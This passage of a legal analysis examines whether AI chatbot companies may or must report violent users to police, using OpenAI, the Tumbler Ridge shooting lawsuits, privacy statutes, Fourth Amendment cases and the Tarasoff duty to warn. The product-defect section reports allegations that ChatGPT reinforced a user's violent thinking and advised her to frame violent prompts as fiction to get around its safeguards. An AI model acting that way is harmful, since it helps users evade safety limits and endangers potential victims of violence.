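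AI companies don't appear to have a scheme of this kind. On 12 May 2026, their main safety association, the Frontier Model Forum, published an issue brief on information sharing and incident response that described the field as "still in the early stages of developing these mechanisms" (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). The brief dealt with the risks of the most advanced models, not with individual users who talk about killing someone. OpenAI's offer to Canada was to bring other companies together to agree on good practice for police referrals, which wouldn't require the companies to warn each other.

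## What the law allows and requires companies to report

*Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) concluded that OpenAI broke no Canadian law by banning Van Rootselaar without telling the police, and would have broken no American law if the events had happened in the United States. Both countries let companies report a dangerous user in an emergency, but neither has a general law requiring them to. The European Union requires some online services to report suspected crimes that threaten life, and that rule may well cover chatbots.

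### The emergency exception in US law

Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986 (18 U.S.C. 2702), companies that carry or store other people's messages may not disclose the contents of those messages to anyone, or a customer's account records to the government, unless one of the act's exceptions applies. Users can sue a company that breaks this rule.

The emergency exception lets a company give messages and records to a government agency in an emergency. The company must believe in good faith that "any person" could die or be badly hurt, and that the agency needs the information "without delay". An honest belief is enough, even if it turns out to be wrong.

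This exception is wider than OpenAI's own threshold. The words "any person" include the user, so the act would let OpenAI refer suicidal adults, though the company chooses not to. In 2002 Congress also removed a requirement that the danger be immediate, although the phrase "without delay" still implies some urgency. The case of the woman with the rifle and the custody hearing four months away might qualify if staff honestly believed the police needed to start work now.

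But a company can't use the exception if it doesn't think there is an emergency. If OpenAI's managers sincerely decided in June 2025 that Van Rootselaar posed no such danger, they would have needed another legal basis for giving her messages to the police, such as her consent to a privacy policy that allows it. The same problem could affect referrals under OpenAI's looser criteria, which cover users who only potentially pose an imminent risk, because a more speculative danger is harder to call an emergency.

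The act also defines a government agency as a US federal, state or local agency. That may be why OpenAI's report on the Brazilian farmer and Anthropic's report on the man in Namyangju both went to the FBI first. A company can give foreign police a user's name and email address without breaking the act, but the emergency exception doesn't cover sending them the user's messages. If the act applies to ChatGPT, OpenAI would therefore need some other legal basis to share a conversation in its direct contacts with Canadian police.

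### Whether the act covers chatbots

Congress wrote the act for email and for companies that processed other firms' data. It covers electronic communication services, which let users send or receive messages, and remote computing services, which store or process data for the public.

ChatGPT fits neither description perfectly. Its users mostly aren't writing to other people, and courts have held that an online shop doesn't become a communication service just because customers can send it messages. ChatGPT stores and processes data, as a remote computing service does, but the act protects that data only if the company isn't authorised to access it for purposes other than storage and processing. OpenAI uses many conversations to improve its models.

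*Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that the act does apply. Pfefferkorn writes that for more than 20 years courts have readily treated what a browser sends to a website as an electronic communication, even though only a computer receives it, and that they have also treated search queries as "contents". She adds that a federal agent cited the act in a warrant application for ChatGPT data, though she admits that the agent may have copied the wording from an earlier application. Her main argument is a good answer to the objection that no person receives the user's messages, but it is weaker against the objection about training, which concerns what OpenAI may do with the data it receives.

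The California Supreme Court could settle part of that second objection, at least for California's courts. In 2024 a lower court ruled that the act did not cover Snap and Meta because they can access users' messages for their own business purposes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, filed a brief urging the justices to disagree. Its case page, *Snap Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County* (2025), still listed the case as pending in July 2026.

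If the act doesn't cover chatbots, companies don't need an exception to refer users to police, though they still have to keep the promises in their privacy policies. Users would also lose a legal protection against many other people who might want their chats, such as an opponent in a lawsuit.

### Judge Corley's ruling on the Tumbler Ridge logs

OpenAI relied on the act when it tried to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations sealed. According to The Canadian Press, Judge Corley found in her 3 December 2026 order that the company had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT.

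The order is narrower than a ruling that the act doesn't apply. American courts presume that the public may see the documents in their files, so OpenAI had to prove its case for secrecy. Another company could make the argument more fully before another judge, and her order wouldn't bind that judge. Still, it gives users reason to doubt that federal law treats a chat with ChatGPT like an email.

OpenAI's other arguments failed partly because they were too general. Corley called a "blanket" request to seal the logs "particularly inappropriate" when the media had already published many of the messages. She also rejected OpenAI's "vague reference" to British Columbia's privacy law, noting that nobody in the province had asserted a privacy interest in the more than a month that the motions had been pending. The plaintiffs wanted possible sexual content involving a minor redacted, but she refused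 that too. ChatGPT's replies to a user who had identified herself as a minor are central to the lawsuits, which accuse OpenAI of negligence.

OpenAI's position in court, that the act covers ChatGPT, fits its published policy, under which American police need a warrant to obtain the content of chats. But if a court agrees, OpenAI will need an exception under the act each time it includes a user's messages in a referral to police.

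### Privacy law in Canada and Europe

Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, PIPEDA, also lets a company disclose personal information without consent to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. If the user is alive, the company must tell them about the disclosure in writing without delay. This notice could be dangerous if the police haven't reached the user yet.

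Another PIPEDA provision lets a company report to a government institution on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a crime that someone has committed or is about to commit. A company reporting a planned shooting would presumably prefer this provision because it doesn't carry the same duty to notify the user. But if a reviewer sees a danger without a clear crime, as when a user says only that she enjoys thinking about an attack, the company may have to rely on the emergency exception.

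Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for anything it does with personal data. It may process data to protect someone's vital interests, essentially their life. It may also rely on its legitimate interests, and the regulation's preamble gives reporting possible crimes to the authorities as an example. The rules for health data are stricter. The vital-interests exception covers such data only when the person it concerns is physically or legally unable to consent, so a company that wants to report a threat that includes a diagnosis may need a different exception or have to leave the diagnosis out.

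European users get ChatGPT from a separate Irish company. OpenAI normally requires foreign police to go through Irish legal channels to get these users' data, but its policy also allows the Irish company to disclose data in an emergency.

### The duty to report child abuse material

18 U.S.C. 2258A requires American companies that learn of an apparent offence involving child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) as soon as reasonably possible. The maximum fine for a first failure to report is $850,000 for a company with at least 100 million monthly users and $600,000 for a smaller one, and the maximums are higher for later failures. The law doesn't require companies to search for the material or monitor accounts. It largely leaves the contents of a report to the company, although Van Dort writes that a report must include the complete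 communication.

The duty to report to NCMEC applies to the same two kinds of service as the Stored Communications Act. If ChatGPT were neither, OpenAI's reports might have been voluntary. A company that argues that one law doesn't cover it could therefore weaken the case that the other does.

Congress hasn't created a similar duty for planned violence, which is harder to identify. An abuse image is illegal in itself and trained staff can usually recognise one on sight, whereas most writing about killing people is legal and a reviewer has to predict what the writer will do. Diab, in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, draws a similar contrast with existing Canadian duties. Doctors must report suspected child abuse, banks must report suspicious transactions and internet providers must report child pornography, but an AI company usually has only fragments of language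 to go on.

Diab slightly overstates the contrast, because a doctor who suspects that a parent caused a bruise is also judging from partial evidence. But the doctor has seen an injury and can ask how it happened, and a bank has a record of actual transactions, while a chatbot company may have only the user's words.

Some senators have tried to require more reporting. In 2015 Dianne Feinstein proposed a duty for online companies to report apparent terrorist activity, modelled on the child abuse law. In 2020 Joe Manchin and John Cornyn introduced a bill to require platforms to report suspicious posts about serious crimes. Neither became law.

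### Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU has a version of the duty that Congress has not adopted. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service that becomes aware of information making it suspect a crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned. It must also give them all the relevant information it has. The duty covers crimes that have happened, are happening or are likely to happen. If the service can't tell which country is concerned, it can notify the authorities where it is based, or Europol.

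This rule covers hosting services of every size, although Van Dort describes it as a rule for large platforms. Fines under the Digital Services Act can reach 6% of a company's annual worldwide turnover.

Article 18 sets a lower threshold than OpenAI's published one, because it requires a suspicion that a crime is likely and doesn't mention imminence. If the woman with the rifle lived in Lyon and a reviewer read her messages, a covered company would probably have to report her even though the hearing was months away. Talk of suicide alone would not trigger the duty, because it isn't a suspected crime against anyone.

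It is less certain that a chatbot is a hosting service, which the act defines as one that stores information provided by its users at their request. A user's prompts in a saved chat history fit this definition fairly well. ChatGPT's replies fit less well because OpenAI's model produced them, but the suspicion would usually arise from the user's own messages. A temporary chat, or one under a zero-retention agreement, is harder to classify because the service may barely store it. OpenAI publishes transparency data under the act, so it would struggle to argue that the act doesn't cover its services at all, but this doesn't prove that Article 18 covers every private chat. No EU court appears to have decided whether a chatbot is a hosting service.

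The duty to report under Article 18 begins when the company "becomes aware", and a separate article bars governments from imposing a general obligation to monitor. A classifier's flag probably doesn't make the company aware if nobody has read the conversation, but the company clearly is aware once a reviewer has read it and suspects a coming attack. OpenAI's published referral total doesn't show how many reports were made under Article 18.

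### Bills since the Tumbler Ridge attack

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. According to *Bill C-34* (2026), a summary by the law firm Torys, operators of large AI chatbots would have to reduce the risk that their chatbots communicate harmful content or encourage dangerous acts. They would also have to take emergency measures in crises, which The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) describes as crisis intervention protocols for self-harm, suicide or violence.

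The bill doesn't require companies to tell the police about violent users. British Columbia asked for this requirement after the shooting, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, named the omission as one of the bill's shortcomings in Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The Government of British Columbia (2026) says it will keep pressing for "a national reporting threshold". The bill leaves much of the detail to later regulations, which could in principle specify when a crisis protocol must involve the police.

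620 CKRM reported that Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, doubted a legal threshold would differ much from the one OpenAI says it already had. If Parliament copied the words "credible" and "imminent", a company could comply with the law and still make the decision OpenAI made in June 2025. Legislators can choose a lower threshold, as Article 18 shows, but companies would then report more people who would never have hurt anyone.

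MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that, as of 5 December, a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony on the bill left and was due to consider amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so a reporting duty is unlikely to be added to the bill without the minister's support.

In the United States, the best-known proposals address dangers other than users who express intent to harm others. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require companies to notify the Department of Commerce of incidents in which the AI itself misbehaves, for example by trying to evade human oversight, according to PYMNTS. The GUARD Act would punish companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves or commit violence, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*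 (Senator Hawley's office, 2026).

Most state laws on crisis messages are mainly about suicide. A typical one, enacted in Colorado, requires companies to have a protocol for messages about self-harm but does not require them to disclose confidential information, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*. California's proposed PAUSE Act also covered users who expressed an intent to harm others. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the user would receive a warning after a first such message, and a second within 72 hours would lead to a pause and human review.

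Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier said the questions that the accused Florida State University gunman asked ChatGPT should at least have prompted an alert to the police, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). But his proposal, as described in WFTV's *Florida AG Uthmeier proposes criminal sanctions for AI chatbots*, would punish a company whose chatbot facilitates or commits a crime. That might encourage companies to report more users, or to make their chatbots refuse more questions. CBS News reported that legislators won't consider the proposal before their March session unless someone calls a special session.

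| Proposal or law | Trigger | Deadline | Penalty | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: Bill C-34 | A crisis involving self-harm, suicide or violence | None for police reports; 24 hours to assess users' complaints about harmful content | Up to 5% of global revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater | In committee, December 2026 |
| Congress: AI Incident Reporting Act | Dangerous behaviour by an AI system | Seven days, to the Commerce Department | Not given in news coverage | Introduced in the House |
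| Congress: GUARD Act | A chatbot solicits a minor to commit self-harm or violence, or engages in sexual conduct with one | No reporting deadline | Criminal penalties | Passed a Senate committee, 30 April 2026 |
| Colorado: chatbot law | A message about suicide or self-harm | Annual report to the attorney general | Not given in the official summary | Enacted |
| California: PAUSE Act | A credible statement of intent to harm oneself or others | Human review after a second statement within 72 hours | Not given in the analysis | Apparently inactive by August 2026 |
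| Florida: attorney general's proposal | A chatbot facilitates or commits a crime | None reported | Fines, court monitoring or suspension of business | Awaiting the March 2027 session |

None of these measures, as described, would require a company to tell the police about a user who seems likely to kill someone. A wider survey for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), covers 98 chatbot bills in 34 states and three in Congress. Its table of the bills that had advanced furthest includes a code for emergency reports to law enforcement, but in late August 2026 no bill in the table had that code. The table omits bills that never passed a chamber and bills that affect chatbots only indirectly, so one of those could contain a reporting duty.

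California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires their developers to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours about a "critical safety incident" that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the term covers events like losing control of a model, so a user's plan to shoot a neighbour wouldn't normally count.

### When a company's search becomes the government's

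An American law that required companies to look for violent users could conflict with the Fourth Amendment, which generally requires the government to get a warrant before searching someone's private papers. The amendment doesn't restrict private companies, so police may usually use what a company found on its own. But a company that searches because the government told it to may count as the government's agent, and the amendment would then apply to its search.

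The Supreme Court considered a similar arrangement in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), a case about drug and alcohol tests that railways gave workers under federal rules. The Court applied the Fourth Amendment even to tests that the rules authorised but didn't require, because the government had strongly encouraged them. It upheld the tests as reasonable, given the danger of train crashes. A law ordering AI companies to scan every chat for violent plans would be harder to defend, because it would cover the private writing of hundreds of millions of people, nearly all of them harmless.

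*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) exposed a problem that can arise even when a company searches voluntarily. AOL's software found that one of four images attached to Walter Ackerman's email matched the hash of a known abuse image. AOL sent the email to NCMEC without opening it, and an analyst there opened the email and all four attachments. The Tenth Circuit, in an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, held that NCMEC was a governmental entity or at least the government's agent. The analyst had carried out a search, because she learnt things that AOL hadn't. (Ackerman's conviction survived. In 2020 the same court let prosecutors keep the evidence because NCMEC had acted in good faith.)

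Later courts have mostly accepted voluntary scanning. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that Yahoo and Facebook had not become government agents, partly because the child abuse law requires companies to report what they find but not to search for it. Courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to view files that no employee has opened. The Fifth Circuit in *Reddick* (2018) and the Sixth in *Miller* (2020) let police view images without a warrant when their hashes matched those of known child abuse images, since the match made the contents almost certain. The Ninth Circuit in *Wilson* (2021) and the Second in *Maher* (2024) concluded that police needed one.

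Police are more likely to conduct a new search when they read a chat than when they open an image that matched a known file's hash. A classifier's flag on a new message is much less certain than a hash match, so an officer who is the first person to read the message learns a great deal from it. If a reviewer at the company has already read it, the officer learns little more than the company knew. Suppose the reviewer read 50 messages and the company sent the police all 5,000 in the account. A defence lawyer could argue that reading the other 4,950 was a new search. Officers could get a warrant for those, or read them without one if a real emergency left no time to get it.

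| Design of a reporting law | Likely Fourth Amendment risk |
|---|---|
| Companies must scan all chats and report threats | High, because the state orders the search |
| Companies pay a penalty for threats they should have found | Uncertain, because the law pushes them to search without ordering it |
| Companies must send software flags, unread, to a government tipline | High, because the tipline's staff would be the first to read the messages |
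| Companies must report serious threats that their staff have read, with no duty to search | Lower, because it resembles the child abuse law |
| Companies must publish and follow their own rules on violent users | Lower, if the companies remain free to decide how they look for threats |

Van Dort proposes that companies report what their algorithms flag to a tipline, which would consult experts before anyone called the police. The experts might well make better decisions than company staff, but if the government ran the tipline or controlled it closely, *Ackerman* would apply, creating the problem in the third row. Requiring a company reviewer to read each conversation first would largely solve this.

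Other proposals already include human review. Anat Lior, writing in The Conversation, suggests a narrow duty that begins only after software has flagged a user and a person has reviewed the case. *Between 988 and 911*, a report from New York University's Center on Technology Policy, also calls for human review. According to a summary by the Social Science Research Council, companies would have to adopt, publish and follow a policy on violence, and refer threats that are credible, specific and imminent. They would keep discretion over less clear cases and have no general duty to monitor.

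Under these designs, a company has to report only what its staff have read, so it can reduce its obligations by having them read less. Legislators could try to prevent this by setting a minimum level of scanning, but that would bring back the compelled search. Text, unlike abuse images, also isn't illegal to possess, so courts might be less willing to let the state demand private conversations without a warrant, even when a company found them voluntarily.

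Mandatory reporting could raise a related problem in Canada, where section 8 of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people against unreasonable searches. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) explains that a law authorising a search must not intrude on privacy more than is reasonably necessary. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy warns that mandatory reporting would make companies monitor and disclose private conversations on a scale that "sits uneasily with Charter protections".

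In the United States, the usual remedy for an unlawful search is to exclude the evidence from trial. An unlawful report could therefore still help police stop a shooting, but prosecutors might be unable to convict the person who planned it. The woman arrested in Lee County would have trouble getting evidence excluded on this ground because, by the investigators' account, Anthropic's reviewers had read her messages before the police did, and no American law had required the company to look for them.

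## Whether a company that has seen a danger owes a duty to warn

OpenAI could lose the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits even if it broke no reporting law in June 2025, because judges also create duties through the law of negligence. Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, was careless, and so caused their injury. The victims' families argue that OpenAI owed them a duty to warn, a legal obligation to alert a potential victim or the authorities to a danger posed by someone else.

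In most of the United States and Canada, people generally have no legal duty to rescue a stranger. A man who watches a stranger's child drown in a pond commits no legal wrong, even if he could easily have saved her. Quebec and France require people to help someone whose life is in danger if they can do so safely, but California and British Columbia have no such general rule. Courts make exceptions for some relationships, such as parent and child, and in 1976 California's highest court made one for therapists.

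### Tatiana Tarasoff's case

In the summer of 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, told Lawrence Moore, a psychologist at the university hospital, that he was going to kill a young woman who had rejected him. He didn't name her, but Moore could easily have worked out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff, who was away in Brazil. Moore asked the campus police to detain him. Officers questioned Poddar, thought he seemed rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Her parents alleged that Moore's superior then told staff to do nothing more to detain him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her that October.

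A trial judge dismissed the parents' lawsuit, but the California Supreme Court revived it in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. The justices held that a therapist who determines that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The duty also applies if a therapist following the standards of the profession would have recognised the danger. Reasonable care might mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. The case went back for trial but ended in a settlement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doctor-Patient Secrecy Has Its Limits*, so no jury decided whether Moore and his colleagues had been careless.

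In *Tarasoff*, the psychologist, Moore, had called the police, and Tatiana Tarasoff's parents complained that nobody had warned her. People still often cite the case as a reason to call the police. A chatbot company can seldom warn a victim, because it may not know who the victim is or how to reach them.

The court also excused the officers who had questioned Poddar, because they lacked the special relationship that would have given them a duty to warn Tarasoff, according to Casebriefs' *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California*. The officers had heard about the threat and met Poddar, so knowing about a danger was not enough to create the duty. Moore had a duty because Poddar was his patient.

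California later narrowed the rule. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a boy in custody had said he would kill a young child in his neighbourhood if the county released him. The county released him to his mother, and within a day he killed a five-year-old. The justices held that the county had no duty to warn the neighbours, because he had not threatened any identifiable child. In 1985 legislators limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient had told them of a serious threat against "a reasonably identifiable victim or victims". A therapist could meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. GoodTherapy's *Tarasoff v. Regents* notes that an appeals court has since extended the rule to threats that a patient's family passes on to the therapist.

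Under these rules, even a licensed therapist might have owed no duty to the victims in Tumbler Ridge. The messages known to predate the June 2025 ban describe a mass-casualty attack but name no target. A therapist who heard a patient talk that way could have called the police, and many would have, but the victims' families would have struggled to show that California law required it.

### The lawsuits

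The family of Maya Gebala filed the first claim against OpenAI in March 2026, in the British Columbia Supreme Court. Gebala, who is 12, was shot three times and survived with a catastrophic brain injury. The claim alleged that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" of the shooter using ChatGPT to plan a mass-casualty event, Fortune (2026) reported.

On 29 April seven families sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in federal court in California, and the Gebalas' lawyers said they were withdrawing the Canadian claim. *Tumbler Ridge victims’ families sue OpenAI* (Sagan, 2026) lists the seven as Gebala's family and the families of the five children and the educational assistant who died at the school. The families accuse the company of negligence, wrongful death, and aiding and abetting a mass shooting, among other claims, and want jury trials (Knight, 2026, *Seven Tumbler Ridge families file lawsuit against OpenAI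 and CEO Sam Altman*).

Thirty more people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on 2 September. The next day David Eby, British Columbia's premier, blamed the new cases on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation, which he called inexcusable and disgraceful (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). OpenAI doesn't appear to have explained publicly why the talks ended. OpenAI's Jason Kwon told Bond that the company would continue to take part in the legal process in good faith.

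British Columbia itself sued OpenAI on 21 September. Its main allegation, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*, is that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police. The province wants OpenAI to repay the province's spending on recovery after the attack. It also wants a court order changing how the company handles conversations that suggest a risk of violence, according to a Korean lawyer's column, *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* (정, 2026). The order might matter more than the money because it could bind OpenAI before any legislature acts.

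By 18 September, OpenAI had filed dozens of motions arguing that the cases would be better tried in British Columbia. It argued that the witnesses and records are there and that the shooting raises questions about the province's "local law enforcement, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation, and schools" (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs replied on 5 November that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account was based in California. They added that British Columbia's wrongful death rules could leave some families able to recover little more than funeral costs (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

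Both sides have reasonable arguments about where the case should be heard, because the evidence about what the police would have done with a warning is mostly in British Columbia and the evidence about why they never got one is mostly in San Francisco. Money probably explains much of the dispute. Moving the case to British Columbia could also weaken the plaintiffs' use of Altman's letter to the town, because a statute there stops courts from treating an apology as an admission of fault. Keeping it in California wouldn't guarantee the plaintiffs California law, since an American judge can keep a case and still apply Canadian law to parts of it.

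McIntyre reports that OpenAI asked the court on 18 November to dismiss all 41 lawsuits filed by then. News reports date a motion with similar arguments to 6 or 7 December, so the company may have filed more than once. The judge has scheduled a hearing on dismissal for 11 February 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). At that stage a judge normally assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides whether the law would give them a remedy. If OpenAI wins on that basis, the public may never learn who made the June decision.

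### The argument for a duty to warn

The plaintiffs' case for a duty to warn has five steps:

1. OpenAI was watching Jesse Van Rootselaar's conversations.
2. Its staff recognised that she might kill people.
3. It had the means to warn the police.
4. A warning would probably have prevented the attack.
5. OpenAI therefore owed the victims a warning.

OpenAI accepts that it reviewed her first account but says it discovered the second only after the attack. If that is true, the plaintiffs can't claim that its staff were watching her in the months just before the attack.

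The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI recognised the danger. The plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the account believed the user posed a credible threat of serious physical harm. One amended complaint, which became public on 8 December, alleges that managers twice rejected a recommendation to contact the police. OpenAI replies that reviewers found no credible and imminent planning, and that none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school or any plaintiff. In its motion to dismiss, it also denies that Altman was involved or that concern for its image or valuation influenced the decision.

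정 points out that OpenAI's threshold is only a company rule, so even if reviewers applied it correctly, the court has to decide whether it meets the standard of care that the law requires. American judges have long reserved that power for themselves. In 1932, a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for not carrying working radios, although few tugboat companies supplied them at the time. OpenAI therefore can't settle the question by showing that it followed its own rules or that other chatbot companies had similar ones.

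OpenAI doesn't seem to deny that it could have contacted the RCMP. The company may argue that it didn't know in June who the user was or where she was, but its records for the first account should show whether it did.

Whether a warning would have worked is much harder to establish. Plaintiffs in a negligence case usually have to show that the defendant's carelessness more likely than not led to the harm. If a police visit in June 2025 would have had a one-in-three chance of preventing the attack eight months later, it would have been well worth making, but the families would still lose on this point. OpenAI made its remarks about policing, mental health care and gun regulation in an argument about where to hold the trial, but they suggest it might also argue here that several institutions already knew about Van Rootselaar and could have done more than OpenAI could. The families can reply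 that none of those institutions knew she was talking about a mass-casualty attack, and that the police had previously taken guns from the home.

Even if the plaintiffs' account is entirely true, OpenAI doesn't automatically have a duty to warn. The man at the pond also watched, understood the danger and could have helped, but he had no duty to do so. The plaintiffs need to show that OpenAI was more than a bystander, either because it had a special relationship with its user or because it helped create the danger.

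Mark Stacey's wife, Shannda Aviugana-Durand, was the educational assistant killed at the school. His lawyers argued in October that OpenAI had a responsibility like the one in *Tarasoff*, because ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI answered that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. In the December motion, it denied having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has after a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026)).

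The lack of a licence doesn't settle the matter, because California recognises other special relationships. In 2018 its Supreme Court held that universities must protect students from foreseeable violence in the classroom, in a case about a student at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had stabbed a classmate. But the university had a relationship with the victim as well as the attacker, whereas OpenAI had no relationship with the pupils and staff in Tumbler Ridge.

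ChatGPT resembled a therapist in that Van Rootselaar told it things people normally say only in confidence, and it answered soothingly, as a counsellor would. Altman has called for therapist-style privacy for such chats, so it is unsurprising that a widower's lawyers want the therapist's duty to apply too. But a therapist chooses to treat a particular patient, meets them regularly and is trained to judge whether they are dangerous, whereas OpenAI's reviewers saw part of a stranger's chat history. The reviewers resemble the campus officers in *Tarasoff*, who had no duty to warn, at least as much as they resemble Moore, the treating psychologist.

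The plaintiffs could also argue that OpenAI took on a duty when it began monitoring for violence. People who start to help and then do it carelessly can be legally responsible, usually where they have made the danger worse or others have relied on them. Nobody in Tumbler Ridge was relying on OpenAI's monitoring, and it is hard to prove that the ban made Van Rootselaar more dangerous, so this argument looks weak.

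The other main argument, that OpenAI helped to create the danger, looks more promising. Under California law, someone who increases the risk of an attack can owe a duty to its victims even without a special relationship. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, rejected this argument against a website where a man had met the dealer who sold him fatal drugs. The court held that the site owed him no duty because its features treated harmless and harmful posts alike. OpenAI can't rely on that reasoning as easily, because ChatGPT wrote half of each conversation. What ChatGPT wrote is the subject of a separate claim, but it also affects whether OpenAI had a duty to warn.

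### The claim that ChatGPT was defective

The plaintiffs separately claim that ChatGPT, especially the GPT-4o model, was a defective product because it accepted and reinforced Van Rootselaar's violent thinking instead of discouraging it. This claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI's reviewers knew, because a manufacturer can be liable for a dangerous design even if nobody at the company had heard of the person who misused the product.

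Stacey's amended complaint alleges that ChatGPT advised her to present violent prompts as fiction to get around its safeguards. It also alleges that the chatbot's final message, on the day of the attack, came in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing". If ChatGPT did advise a user on how to get around its own safeguards, that is a good example of what a design defect in a chatbot might look like.

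OpenAI answers that ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 of her prompts, and again cites the more than 500 times it urged her to seek help. These figures don't show what ChatGPT did after she rephrased a request. A brake manufacturer couldn't answer a claim about a fatal crash by counting the times the brakes had worked. The refusal rate is also unclear, since it would be about 18% if all 10,000 messages were hers and about 36% if half were ChatGPT's replies.

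The plaintiffs also allege that updates in the autumn of 2025 made violent content easier to get. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says that Van Rootselaar complained about the newer versions after a run of safe replies and said she would use another AI model. By the same account, her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. That would be good evidence that the updates made ChatGPT safer, but it also suggests that she had been getting what she wanted from the older versions. If she did switch, another company may hold some of her later messages.

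A court first has to decide whether a conversation can be a product. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim by two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. It held that product liability covers the physical book but not the ideas in it. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida took a different approach in a suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who used the companion chatbot Character.AI. She let claims about the app's design, rather than the ideas it expressed, go ahead, and said she wasn't yet prepared to hold that its output was speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed her approach.

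OpenAI argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots in the same way as books and video games. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow in the Florida State University case has told a federal court that the First Amendment can't protect the company. ChatGPT wrote its replies for one user, based partly on that user's earlier messages, whereas a book has the same text for every reader. That makes the replies more like personal advice than publishing, although the First Amendment protects much personal advice too. In any case, the defence is a poor answer to the duty-to-warn claim, in which the families object to what OpenAI failed to tell the police.

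The claim of aiding and abetting is harder to prove. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that platforms had not aided an Islamic State attack just by failing to remove the group's supporters. The Court required conscious, culpable participation in the wrongdoing. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can point to tailored replies, which the platforms in *Taamneh* didn't write. They would still have trouble showing that OpenAI itself knowingly helped the shooter, since its software's replies repeatedly included advice to get help and its staff banned her account.

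Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, was the first by a state. The suit, which is separate from the state's criminal investigation, accuses the company of failing to warn users that ChatGPT could be dangerous while marketing it as safe and reliable, even for children. Such a warning resembles a product safety label more than a report to the police. The case followed two shootings whose alleged gunmen had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning them. OpenAI said that its models repeatedly encouraged both people to seek support and that it had cooperated with law enforcement (Condon (2026), in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*).

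### Section 230 and the Buffalo ruling

Social media companies usually defeat lawsuits about their users' posts with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. The law bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a user libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not Meta.

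In *Patterson v. Meta*, the families of people killed in the 2022 Buffalo supermarket shooting tried to avoid Section 230 by arguing that the platforms' recommendation algorithms were defectively designed products that had addicted the gunman and fed him racist material. The defendants included Meta, Google, Reddit and Discord. A trial judge let the cases continue in 2024, but a New York appeals court dismissed them by three votes to two on 25 July 2025.

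The majority held that choosing which posts to show people is part of publishing, so Section 230 protected the platforms. If the recommendations were instead the platforms' own speech, the First Amendment would protect them. The majority called this a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" position in the companies' favour. The dissenters thought the families were suing over the companies' own conduct, because the algorithms pushed material at users who hadn't asked for it.

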